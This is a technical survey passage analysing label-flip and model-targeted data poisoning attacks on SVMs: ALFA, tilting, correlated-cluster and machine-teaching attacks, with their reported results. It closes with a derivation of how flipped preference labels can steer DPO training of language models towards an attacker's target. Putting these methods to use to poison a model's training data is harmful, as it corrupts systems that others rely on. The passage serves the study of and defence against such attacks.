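ALFA did the most damage in every row. Its advantage over furthest-first was largest for the RBF kernel on the parabolic pattern, where it raised the error to 40.8%, compared with 12.9% for furthest-first. The later passes should help in cases like this. Under an RBF kernel, the influence of a flipped sample fades with distance, so mislabelling scattered, remote samples may leave most of the boundary unchanged.

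Xiao, Xiao and Eckert draw two conclusions from these runs that are too broad. They write that random flips hardly change the error. This is true of the linear pattern, but on the parabolic one random flips nearly doubled the RBF classifier's error. They also call nearest-first the least effective strategy, although random flipping did less damage in three of the four rows. The third row also overstates the attack's success, because a straight boundary cannot follow a parabola and that classifier was already wrong on almost a quarter of the test samples before the attack.

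### How many flips make a classifier useless

The larger experiment used ten datasets from the website of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library. They range from census records (a9a) to satellite images (satimage). Each training and test set had equal numbers of both classes, so a classifier that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, has an error of 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set C to 1 throughout and recorded the share of labels that each strategy had to flip to push the test error to 50%. The figures below are for 200 training samples, averaged over 60 repetitions:

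| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| connect-4 | 40.1% | 24.4% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
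| gisette | 47.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 28.4% | 17.8% |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| seismic | 40.7% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

Nearest-first needed more flips than random flipping on every dataset with either kernel, often over 70% of the labels. This is expected because flipping a label near the boundary adds little to the loss.

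Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. Their results for the RBF kernel fully support this. They repeated the measurement with 100 and 300 training samples, and ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30 combinations of dataset and size. With 300 samples, it needed about half to five-sixths as many flips as furthest-first.

The linear results don't support the claim. Furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA in 12 of the 30 combinations, tied in two and needed more in 16. On a9a, connect-4 and letter, it needed fewer at all three sizes. Random flipping needed fewer flips than either method on dna with 100 and 200 samples. Since ALFA starts from roughly the same choice as furthest-first, its later passes must sometimes have replaced a more damaging set of flips with a less damaging one. This can happen because ALFA's objective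 is only a substitute for test error. A practical remedy would be to try both sets of flips on validation data and keep the one that causes more error.

Distance probably matters more under a linear kernel because a remote sample keeps its influence. In a later study of label flips, Xiao and colleagues again found that furthest-first did well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF ones. The 50% mark, however, tests large budgets. Reaching it against a linear SVM usually requires mislabelling at least a fifth of the data, whereas Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that ALFA's advantage over furthest-first is clearest when the budget is small.

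### Were the RBF classifiers sound to begin with?

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that flipping 10% of the labels made an SVM with an RBF kernel no better than random guessing on many datasets. They explain that the kernel maps samples into an infinite-dimensional space, where they lie so sparsely that one flip can shift the boundary substantially.

The results for random flips suggest that ALFA succeeded on some datasets because the classifiers were already weak. ALFA reached 50% error by flipping at most 10% of the labels on acoustic, connect-4, covtype, ijcnn1 and seismic. Random flips also did best on these five datasets, reaching 50% error with between 6.6% and 24% of the labels flipped. On covtype with 100 training samples, two or three random flips were enough on average, so the classifier was probably not much better than guessing before the attack. The published error curves support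 this explanation. Under the RBF kernel, the error on connect-4, covtype and ijcnn1 is about 35% or higher even for the smallest budgets.

The settings may be the cause. Xiao and colleagues later chose them by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out parts of the training data, and got C = 8 for acoustic and seismic and C = 64 for ijcnn1 with the RBF kernel. The 2012 experiments used C = 1 for all three datasets, and the paper does not report the kernel width. If the kernel was too narrow, most test samples would have been far from every training sample, with a score close to the bias b. Equal classes keep b near zero, but a few flips in one direction would unbalance the classes, push b away from zero and put most test samples in the same class. On a balanced test set, the error would then be close to 50%. This is conjecture, but it would explain the covtype figures.

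Even so, the RBF kernel seems more vulnerable on some datasets where the classifier was sound. On dna and gisette, ALFA needed to flip 17–18% of the 200 labels against the RBF kernel, compared with about 40% for random flipping. Against a linear SVM on the same data, ALFA needed 38–44%. The two kernels were much closer on satimage, at 22.3% and 25.5%. Across the five datasets with stronger classifiers, ALFA needed to flip 11–22% of the labels, about half or less of what random flipping required.

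To ruin the RBF classifier, ALFA had to flip a larger share of the labels on nine of the ten datasets when the training set grew from 100 to 300 samples. On acoustic, the share rose from 2.9% to 7.8%, or from about 3 labels to 23. Some of this increase may arise because more training data usually lowers the classifier's error before the attack. For the linear kernel, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe the share as roughly stable, but it fell by about eight percentage points on gisette and ijcnn1 and by ten on satimage.

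They also consider it an advantage that ALFA kept error rates near 50% as the budget grew, whereas furthest-first pushed the error rates of some RBF classifiers above 50%. A defender who notices that a classifier is wrong 60% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 60% of the time. This argument makes sense only if the defender has trustworthy labels to check against. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible, the aim stated in the original bilevel problem, would prefer the result from furthest-first.

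### Reruns on other data

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) ran ALFA against an RBF SVM on Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. With C = 10, final test accuracy fell from 96.8% on clean labels to 94.6% with 5% of the labels flipped, 89.3% with 10% and 75.0% with 25%. This damage is serious, but the drop at 10% is much smaller than in the 2012 experiments, which fits the view that the most extreme 2012 figures came from the weakest classifiers. The same poisoned labels hurt a neural network more, cutting its accuracy from 96.0% to 65.8% with 25% flipped. In 2012, ALFA had also done considerable damage to an SVM with a built-in correction for label noise.

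Label flips look much weaker than attacks that also control the features. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested a variant of ALFA on the Enron emails. The attacker took samples from the test set, flipped their labels and added them to the training data if they passed a simple outlier filter. With 3% poisoned data, the test error rose by only 2 percentage points. Attacks that also optimised the features raised it by 15 to 20 points with the same share of poisoned data, even though they faced stricter filters.

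The comparison only approximates a test of the original ALFA, which relabels existing samples and can therefore remove correctly labelled ones from the training set. The 3% budget was also small compared with the 2012 experiments, where an attacker had to flip about 17% of the labels to reduce even the most fragile linear SVM to guessing. But 3% is a more realistic share for an attacker to control, and at that level being free to choose features made far more difference than choosing which samples to mislabel.

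## Four label-flip algorithms tested on the same classifiers

ALFA's alternating search can settle on a poor set of flips, so modest damage may reflect a weak search rather than the limits of relabelling. Xiao and colleagues tested this in a comparison, first published in 2015, of ALFA and three other searches on the same SVMs. One of the three treats labels as continuous numbers, one looks for flips that tilt the decision boundary, and one builds up groups of flips that do harm together. All four searches assume a white-box attacker who can flip at most L labels, and none needs a validation set.

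### Labels as continuous numbers

The alfa-cr attack, where "cr" stands for "continuous relaxation", lets each label z take any value within a fixed range instead of only −1 or +1. The attacker can therefore use a gradient to adjust the labels, just as they can to adjust the pixels of an added digit.

A sample with a fractional label has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − z f(x)), and it adds αz k(xᵢ, x) to the classifier's score at x. With z = 0.5, the loss disappears only when the score reaches 2, and the sample can add at most half as much to the score as before. With z = 0, it has no pull at all. Moving a label from +1 to −1 therefore fades out a true sample and fades in a false one. The algorithm takes about N gradient steps in total:

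1. Start from the true labels and train the SVM.
2. Compute the gradient of the damage with respect to every label, move all the labels a short distance along it and bring any that leave the permitted range back to its limit.
3. Update the SVM and remember the labels if the damage is the highest so far.
4. After every N/L steps, allow one more flip. Return to the true labels and fully flip those that moved furthest in the best solution so far.
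5. Stop when L labels are flipped.

With 200 steps and 20 flips, for example, the algorithm adds a flip after every ten steps.

The gradient comes from the same reasoning as in the 2012 attack that adds samples: margin support vectors must stay on their edges while the labels change slightly. For a change in one label zᵢ, the conditions are

Σₜ Qₛₜ ∂αₜ + zₛ ∂b + zₛ k(xₛ, xᵢ) αᵢ + δₛᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0  for every margin support vector s

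Σₜ zₜ ∂αₜ + αᵢ = 0

where t runs over the margin support vectors, Qₛₜ = zₛ zₜ k(xₛ, xₜ), and δₛᵢ is 1 if s and i are the same sample and 0 otherwise.

In these equations, αᵢ and δₛᵢ are both zero if sample i is a reserve point, so a small change in its label has no effect on the SVM. The gradient for that label is therefore zero, and the search does not change it until other changes turn the sample into a support vector. Reserve points are often good candidates for a full flip, so the search can miss good flips.

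The gradient can also mislead the attacker about margin support vectors. Suppose there are only two samples, at −1 and 1, with matching labels and C = 1. The SVM is f(x) = x. If the attacker lowers the right-hand label to 0.8, the SVM must raise that sample's score to 1.25 to keep it on its margin edge. The new classifier is f(x) = 1.125x + 0.125, and its boundary has moved left, away from the sample whose label the attacker is trying to falsify. The boundary starts to move back only when the label falls below about 0.64, and the SVM misclassifies the sample once the label is below 0.25.

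A pure gradient search would stop at 0.64, because the attack's measure of damage includes the margin term ½‖w‖², which rises until that point and then falls, even though no sample is misclassified. The rounding step lets the attack continue, because it flips whichever label has moved furthest, even if that label is still positive.

### Tilting the boundary

The tilting attack, alfa-tilt, adapts the 2011 method of Biggio and colleagues. The original method used a scoring rule to generate many candidate sets of label flips and kept the set that caused the highest test error. Alfa-tilt uses the same rule but keeps the set that turns the boundary furthest.

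The score for sample i is

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ

and the attacker flips the L samples with the lowest scores. The term αᵢ/C is the sample's weight in the original SVM as a share of the maximum. The term sᵢ is yᵢ f(xᵢ), which measures how confidently the original SVM classifies the sample correctly. The term qᵢ is the same quantity for an SVM with random weights and a random bias. The algorithm divides each set of s and q values by its largest member, and both β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.1.

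With these settings, the SVM weight has the most influence on the score. A reserve point with s = 1 and q = 1 scores −0.2, whereas an error support vector with s = −0.3 and q = 1 scores 0.93. The attack therefore flips reserve points first and uses confidence and the random boundary mainly to choose among them.

The attack preferentially flips positive samples on the positive side of a random boundary and negative samples on its negative side. The flipped labels all contradict that boundary, so together they pull the SVM towards its reverse. Flips chosen at random have no such common direction. The algorithm trains an SVM on the flipped labels and measures the tilt. It repeats this with a new random boundary each time and keeps the best of N attempts.

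To measure the tilt, the attack uses the cosine of the angle between the original weight vector w and the new one w′:

cos θ = ⟨w′, w⟩ / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

The kernel supplies all three quantities, so the formula also works for curved boundaries. A cosine of 1 means no tilt, 0 means a right angle and −1 means a complete reversal. The largest tilt therefore requires the smallest cosine, but Xiao and colleagues write the problem as maximising the cosine, and their pseudocode does the same. Implementing it as printed would keep the candidate that tilts the boundary least.

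Even with the correct sign, the angle is an imperfect measure of damage. Xiao and colleagues justify it by assuming that the data are spread uniformly in the space where the SVM draws its boundary. If the boundary also passes through the centre of a round cloud of samples, a tilt of 18 degrees changes the predictions for 10% of them. Real classes form clusters, so a large tilt through the gap between them may cause few errors. The angle also ignores the bias b, so it misses attacks that shift the boundary without tilting it, which can misclassify an entire class. In the earlier example with samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2, one flip reduced w to zero, which leaves the angle undefined even though half the predictions are wrong.

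### Growing groups of flips

The correlated-clusters attack searches directly for labels that cause errors. It trains an SVM on each candidate set of labels and counts the training samples whose true labels the SVM gets wrong. "Correlated" means only that the flips increase the error in combination.

The attack starts with several random single flips, each of which forms a group. For each group, it tries a random selection of changes to one label, about L of them on average. It then proceeds in rounds:

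1. Take the most harmful change found so far in any group and apply it to make a new group.
2. If the new group has more than L flips, undo the flip whose removal leaves the most damage.
3. Test about L random changes to the new group.
4. Discard the least harmful group and start the next round.

After N rounds, the attack returns the most harmful group it has seen.

Unlike a simple greedy search, which never reverses a flip, this attack maintains several groups and can undo a flip that no longer helps, so a poor early choice matters less. It still favours changes that do immediate harm, as a greedy search does, and counting errors gives it less guidance than a hinge loss would. Its advantage is that the error count is close to what the attacker wants to increase, whereas ALFA and the tilting attack both optimise a substitute.

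### Twenty flips in 200 samples

Xiao and colleagues first compared the attacks on a linear and a parabolic pattern in the plane, as in the 2012 tests of ALFA. They trained on 200 samples, flipped 20 labels and measured the error on 800 test samples, with C = 1 and, for the RBF kernel, γ = 0.5. For random flipping, they kept the best of ten draws, which is a stronger baseline than a single draw.

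| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | Continuous labels | Tilting | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 2.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 16.4% | 11.9% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 25.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
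| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 2.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 14.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 21.8% |

The most damaging attack was the clusters attack on the parabolic pattern with an RBF kernel. Flipping 10% of the labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%, or from 20 misclassified test samples to 174. ALFA raised the error to only 14.6% with the same budget, so its search did not find a much more damaging set of flips that was available.

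A result from learning theory helps explain how flipping 10% of the labels can cause about 20% error. Xiao and colleagues cite a lower bound of 2η on the error that an adversary can force by corrupting a share η of the labels. Suppose a region contains 20% of the training samples and the attacker flips half of the labels in it. It is then impossible to tell from the labels which half is true. With one more flip, most of the region's labels would be false, and a flexible classifier that follows the majority would get the whole region wrong. The bound concerns the worst case and does not limit the damage to a particular SVM, but it suggests why concentrated flips do so much more harm than scattered ones.

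The clusters attack did the most damage in two rows and tied with ALFA in another, but the tilting attack beat it on the linear pattern with an RBF kernel. On the linear pattern with a linear SVM, random flipping did slightly more damage than either ALFA or the tilting attack, although Xiao and colleagues write that their four attacks produce higher errors than the simple rules. The gap with ALFA was only five test samples, and each row shows a single training set, so small differences in the table mean little. As in 2012, the linear SVM was already failing on the parabolic pattern, so that row provides almost no evidence about the attacks.

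The results also bear on a disagreement about which labels an attacker should flip. Bal and colleagues argue that false labels far from the boundary are easy to spot and that flipping support vectors does more damage. In their own training method, the simulated attacker ranks samples by dual weight and flips a random selection from the top of the list. The tilting attack does nearly the opposite, yet on the linear pattern with an RBF kernel it raised the error to 16.4%, compared with 6.3% for flipping the samples nearest the boundary and 2.4% for flipping the furthest. Furthest-first also tends to choose reserve points, so a low weight in the original SVM cannot by itself explain the tilting attack's success. The combined effect of the flips seems to matter more than the position of each one. The experiment did not test Bal and colleagues' claim that false labels far from the boundary are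 easy to spot.

### Five real datasets

For the main test, Xiao and colleagues drew 500 samples from each of five datasets on the LIBSVM website and used a separate test set of 500. They chose C and γ by five-fold cross-validation, which avoids the fixed C that was one weakness of the 2012 experiments.

| Dataset | Features | C, linear kernel | C, RBF kernel | γ, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
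| dna | 124 | 0.0078 | 1 | 0.0078 |
| acoustic | 51 | 0.016 | 8 | 0.062 |
| ijcnn1 | 23 | 4 | 64 | 0.12 |
| seismic | 51 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| splice | 60 | 0.062 | 4 | 0.062 |

They then increased the share of flipped labels from 0 to 20% and averaged the test error over five folds. They report that at 20%, all four optimised attacks came close to 50% error, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping hardly reached 30%. The optimised attacks had therefore made the classifiers useless at a flip rate where the simple rules did much less damage.

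These round figures summarise ten sets of curves and leave out some variation. Xiao and colleagues single out the clusters attack, which reached almost 50% on dna and seismic with an RBF kernel. ALFA and the tilting attack achieved similar results on acoustic and ijcnn1 with the same kernel. Furthest-first again did well only against linear SVMs, so the choice of search seems to matter most when the boundary can curve.

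The clusters attack needs more computing time than the others. Xiao and colleagues describe the increase as significant but give no timings. Their pseudocode allows a rough estimate, because the attack trains a new SVM for every change it tests. With 100 flips among 500 samples, each round tests about 100 changes, and the attack needs at least 100 rounds, so it trains more than 10,000 SVMs. ALFA usually settles after training five to ten. The tilting attack trains one SVM per attempt, and the continuous attack updates one at each step, starting from the previous solution.

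An attacker with a few hundred samples and a single target can manage 10,000 short training runs. The computation is a greater obstacle for researchers who want to repeat an attack across many datasets, budgets and defences. This may be why later work has mostly adopted the attacks that need less computation. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists ALFA, tilting, furthest-first and nearest-first as its main label-flip attacks. Bal and colleagues also use ALFA and tilting, together with the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues. A defence that withstands ALFA and tilting has not necessarily been tested against the most damaging flips available, since the clusters attack did about one and a half times as much damage as ALFA, and two and a half times as much as tilting, on the parabolic pattern.

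### Why bounded kernels did not protect the SVM

These attacks succeeded against RBF kernels, which was surprising because robust statistics had given reasons to expect them to fail. RBF kernels are bounded, unlike linear ones. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which the influence function of SVMs and related classifiers is bounded. Xiao and colleagues read this work as advice to use bounded kernels and describe their own results as somewhat contradicting it.

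The influence function measures how quickly a trained classifier changes when a tiny share ε of the data moves to a single point z:

IF(z) = limit as ε → 0 of [S((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − S(P)] / ε

Here P is the distribution of the data, δ_z places all its weight on z, and S(P) is the classifier trained on P. If the influence function is bounded, an outlier at z has limited influence, however remote z is. Whether the function is bounded depends on the loss as well as the kernel. For regression with a Gaussian kernel, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) shows that the influence function is bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded. The logistic loss meets this condition, but the squared loss does not.

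A bounded influence can still be large. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives an upper limit on the influence of 2‖k‖∞|L|₁/λ for smooth losses. Here ‖k‖∞ reflects the largest kernel value, |L|₁ is the steepest slope of the loss, and λ is the weight on keeping the classifier simple. In SVM notation, λ is proportional to 1/(nC), so the limit on the effect of one sample among n is a small multiple of C.

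The hinge loss has a kink, so this result does not cover it, but its dual weights lead to a similar conclusion. Under an RBF kernel, flipping a sample's label can change its own contribution to the score at its location by up to 2C. With C = 1, this maximum change equals the difference between the scores at the two margin edges. Twenty flips close together can easily change the predictions around them without any sample exceeding its limit.

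The theory and the experiments also concern different attackers. A bounded kernel limits an attacker who can place a sample arbitrarily far away, but an attacker who only flips labels cannot move samples. Even a linear kernel's values are then bounded, so the RBF kernel protects against something this attacker cannot do. It does seem to help against remote flips. On the linear pattern, both kernels had the same error before the attack, and furthest-first flipping raised it to 4.9% for the linear SVM but only 2.4% for the RBF SVM.

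A curved boundary can be a disadvantage against coordinated flips, because it can bend around a group of false labels that a straight boundary would have to cut through or ignore. Xiao and colleagues suggest that non-linear kernels may make an SVM less secure for this reason. Results on the linear pattern offer some support, since the most damaging attack reached 16.4% with the RBF kernel and 10.0% with the linear one. But the clusters attack did almost as much damage to the linear SVM as to the RBF one, and on the real datasets the four attacks behaved similarly with both kernels.

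The kernels in the real-data comparison also differ in C, which cross-validation set higher for the RBF kernel on all five datasets, from twice the linear value on seismic to about 500 times on acoustic. C is not directly comparable between the two kernels, because their values differ in scale, but a higher C lets each false label carry more weight. Separating the effect of the curved boundary from that of weaker regularisation would require an experiment that varied C separately for each kernel.

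## Steering training towards a model chosen in advance

In the four searches, the attacker accepts whatever classifier the flipped labels produce. An attacker can instead choose the target model first and then look for data that lead training to it. This simplifies the bilevel problem, because the attacker already knows what the solution to the inner problem should be. It also allows more varied goals, such as a model that fails on one group of people or gives a misleading weight to one feature.

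### Machine teaching as an attack

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, drew attention to the problem of finding the best training set for a given learner and target model, and saw uses for it in education. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put an attacker in the teacher's place. The attacker wants the trained model to be close to the target but also wants to change the data as little as possible. For a linear SVM and an attacker who can change features but not labels, the problem is

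minimise over X:  ½‖w(X) − w*‖² + (ρ/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where X₀ holds the original features, w(X) is the weight vector that the SVM learns from the altered ones, w* is the target and ρ sets the price of effort.

Like the 2012 attack that adds samples, this attack follows a gradient derived from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the SVM's optimum. Unlike the 2012 attack, it can move all the training samples at once. Its gradient is cruder because it ignores how retraining changes the dual weights.

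In one test, the attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that mattered for the quality of 1,600 wines. Mei and Zhu created the target model by relabelling the wines according to their alcohol content and training an SVM on the relabelled data. The attack reached the target weights with an effort of 370. A simpler method, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model had no hinge loss, needed an effort of 515. This kind of attack may be aimed at an expert who reads the weights, and it can succeed without raising the test error much.

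The form of the attack depends on how effort is measured. Mei and Zhu also attacked a linear regression on the number of days that a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The number fell by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this trend. If effort is the sum of squared changes, their formulas give an attack that alters nearly every year, but none by more than about five days. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by about 172 days, which anybody checking the data would notice.

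Mei and Zhu (2015) applied the approach to label flips in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*. They define the gain from a flip as the target model's loss on the true label minus its loss on the false one. The attacker chooses the flips with the highest total gain that the budget allows. This gain is the part of ALFA's score that refers to the new classifier, but calculated with the target model instead, so the attacker never has to retrain. When some flips use more of the budget than others, this is a knapsack problem, and Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that a greedy search achieves at least 39% of the best total gain.

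A high total gain does not ensure that training produces the target model. Mei and Zhu acknowledge that their objective only encourages this, because it measures how well the target fits the new labels, not whether another model fits them better. They tested the attack on 699 breast cancer samples, aiming to reverse the sign of one weight, and compared it only with random flips. They wrote that they knew of no earlier label-flip attacks, although their other paper of that year cites ALFA.

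### Adding samples one at a time

The missing comparison with other models is central to the attack of Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Their attacker knows the training data and the learner, and can add samples with any label and any features within the permitted range. Write θₚ for the target model and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of model θ on one sample. The algorithm is:

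1. Train the learner on the clean data and all the samples added so far. Call the result θₜ.
2. Find the permitted sample (x, y) with the largest value of ℓ(θₜ; x, y) − ℓ(θₚ; x, y).
3. Add this sample to the training set.
4. Repeat until the largest difference falls below a set threshold or the budget runs out.

The current model fits the chosen sample badly and the target fits it well, so adding the sample tends to move the trained model towards the target. For an SVM, the difference between the two hinge losses is piecewise linear, and a standard solver can find its exact maximum. For logistic regression, the attacker has to use an approximate search.

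For example, the four samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2 give the SVM f(x) = x. Suppose the target is f(x) = ½x − ½, with its boundary at 1, and features must lie between −2 and 2. A sample at 2 with the label −1 has a loss of 3 under the current model and 1.5 under the target. This difference of 1.5 is the largest available, so the attacker adds the sample. The retrained SVM is f(x) = ⅔x − ⅓, and the largest difference falls to 0.5, again at 2 with the label −1. Adding a second copy overshoots the target, and the SVM now assigns everything to the negative class. The largest difference rises to 1.5 again, but for a sample at 2 with its correct label, +1. The algorithm therefore corrects itself, but it does not approach the target steadily.

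### What the two theorems say

Suya and colleagues measure the distance from the trained model to the target by the largest loss difference on any permitted sample, the same quantity that the algorithm maximises in step 2. Their convergence theorem states that within T steps the algorithm produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

ε = (α(T) + G) / (γT)

Here G is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does, including the regularisation term. That term appears in the theorem's proof but is missing from its statement. The constant γ is positive and depends on the target and the regularisation strength.

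The term α(T) comes from online learning, in which a learner receives one sample at a time and always adopts the model that best fits all samples so far. The learner's regret is the extra loss it accumulates compared with the best fixed model. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, regret grows no faster than log T. The target is a fixed model, so the T loss differences, multiplied by γ, add up to at most α(T) + G. The smallest difference is at most their average, which gives the formula. The distance therefore shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, although the paper's abstract gives the slower rate 1/√T.

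The theorem applies to the best of the T models, which may not be the last, so the attacker should keep the best training set found. The theorem also requires the target to be attainable, meaning that some training set would make the learner produce it.

A second theorem gives a minimum number of added samples. Let J(θ) be the learner's training objective on the N clean samples, with the losses summed and the regularisation term Nλ·½‖w‖². For any competing model θ, the attacker needs at least

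(J(θₚ) − J(θ)) / (max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θₚ; x, y)] + λ(½‖w‖² − ½‖wₚ‖²))

samples to produce the target exactly. The numerator is the competing model's lead over the target on the clean data. The denominator is the most by which one added sample can reduce that lead. Every competing model gives a valid bound, so the attacker or defender can use the highest, and the models trained during the attack provide good candidates. In the example, the clean SVM gives a bound of 0.7, or at least one sample. The SVM trained after the first addition gives 1.4, so the attacker needs at least two.

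### Results on three datasets

Suya and colleagues tested linear SVMs on census records (Adult), handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST) and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). On Adult, the attacker wanted the SVM to classify a group of low-income people as high-income. The table gives accuracy on that group, which was 100% before the attack. On the other datasets, the attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy, which was 98.9% for MNIST and 98.5% for Dogfish before the attack.

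| Dataset and target | Clean training samples | Samples added | Lower bound | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group 0, target 0% | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Adult, group 1, target 0% | 15,682 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult, group 2, target 0% | 15,682 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, target 94.0% | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
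| MNIST, target 88.8% | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, target 83.3% | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Dogfish, target 89.3% | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Dogfish, target 78.3% | 1,800 | 89 | 45 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Dogfish, target 67.2% | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 71.7% | 71.8% |

The last column covers the KKT attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which also aims at a target model. It uses the fact that two distinct samples, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, are enough to produce any attainable two-class SVM. The attacker must fix the number of samples in advance and rerun the whole optimisation to change it.

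For general errors, the two attacks did about equally well against SVMs. Suya and colleagues' attack did better on the Adult groups, where the KKT attack was also erratic: it left accuracy on group 0 at 1.1% with four-fifths of the samples but at 15.4% with all of them. Against logistic regression, the KKT attack mostly failed because its optimisation problem is no longer convex. On one Adult group, it left accuracy at 95.8%, while Suya and colleagues' attack reduced it to 0.5%.

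### Choosing a target, and targets out of reach

On Adult, the attack adds close to the lower bound on the number of samples, and Suya and colleagues call it nearly optimal there. This applies only to reaching a particular model. In a further test on Adult groups selected by the same rule, they used better targets and reached 0% accuracy with 1,252, 1,268 and 1,179 samples, all well below the lower bounds in the table. The choice of target can therefore matter more than how efficiently the attack reaches it.

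To make the original target models, the attacker takes training samples with a high loss under the clean model, flips their labels, adds several copies of each and trains a model on the result. After trying various cut-offs and numbers of copies, the attacker keeps a model that meets the goal and has a low loss on the clean data. The flipped copies could themselves serve as a crude poisoning attack. On MNIST, an attack of this kind needed 6,510 samples to cause 5% error, while steering the SVM towards the resulting model took 1,737.

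The loss on clean data matters because, by the convergence theorem, a smaller G allows the same distance with fewer samples. Suya and colleagues improved the recipe by recomputing which samples have a high loss as the model changes. For a target with about 15% error, this reduced the total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and the number of added samples from 6,762 to 3,206. They also found that it helps to choose a target with more error than the attacker needs. With a 15%-error target and added samples equal to 15% of the clean data, the attack cut accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 93.9% for the best attack that maximises error directly.

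Some target models cannot be reached with any amount of poisoned data. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 always gives an SVM an average loss of 1, so training will never produce a model whose regularisation term alone exceeds 1. This rules out targets with a very large w. Other targets are attainable but require more poisoned samples than the attacker can add. A convex learner reaches the target only if the gradient of its training objective is zero there, so the added samples must cancel the gradient of the clean data. If features are bounded, each sample can cancel only a limited amount. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a threshold for the share of poisoned data that a given target requires, and calls the underlying notion model poisoning reachability. The experiments support the threshold but suggest that it could be sharper.

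### Flipped preferences in language-model training

An attacker who can only flip labels has to cancel the gradient with the samples already in the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (May 2026) study this problem for language models trained on human preferences in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these labels without first fitting a separate model of what people like.

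The analysis assumes a log-linear model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and chooses it with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training changes only the weights θ. The loss for one pair is then

log(1 + exp(−t)),  with t = oβ Δψ·(θ − θ₀)

where o is the label (+1 or −1), Δψ is the difference between the features of the two responses, θ₀ is the reference model and β is a constant. This is logistic regression on feature differences, a close relative of the linear SVM.

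Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The pair's gradient is −oβσ(−t)Δψ before a flip and oβσ(t)Δψ afterwards. Since σ(t) and σ(−t) add up to 1, the flip changes the gradient by

v = oβ Δψ

whatever the current weights are. If g is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target, the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors v add up to −g. A quadratic penalty makes the objective strongly convex, so a sum that misses −g by a small amount still brings the trained weights close to the target.

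This calculation also works for an SVM, with a small adjustment. Under the hinge loss, flipping a sample's label changes the gradient by yx if the sample lies beyond either margin edge and by 2yx if it lies between them. These vectors depend on the model, but an attacker with a fixed target needs to compute them only for that target. Because the training objective is convex, a zero gradient at the target is enough to make it a minimiser.

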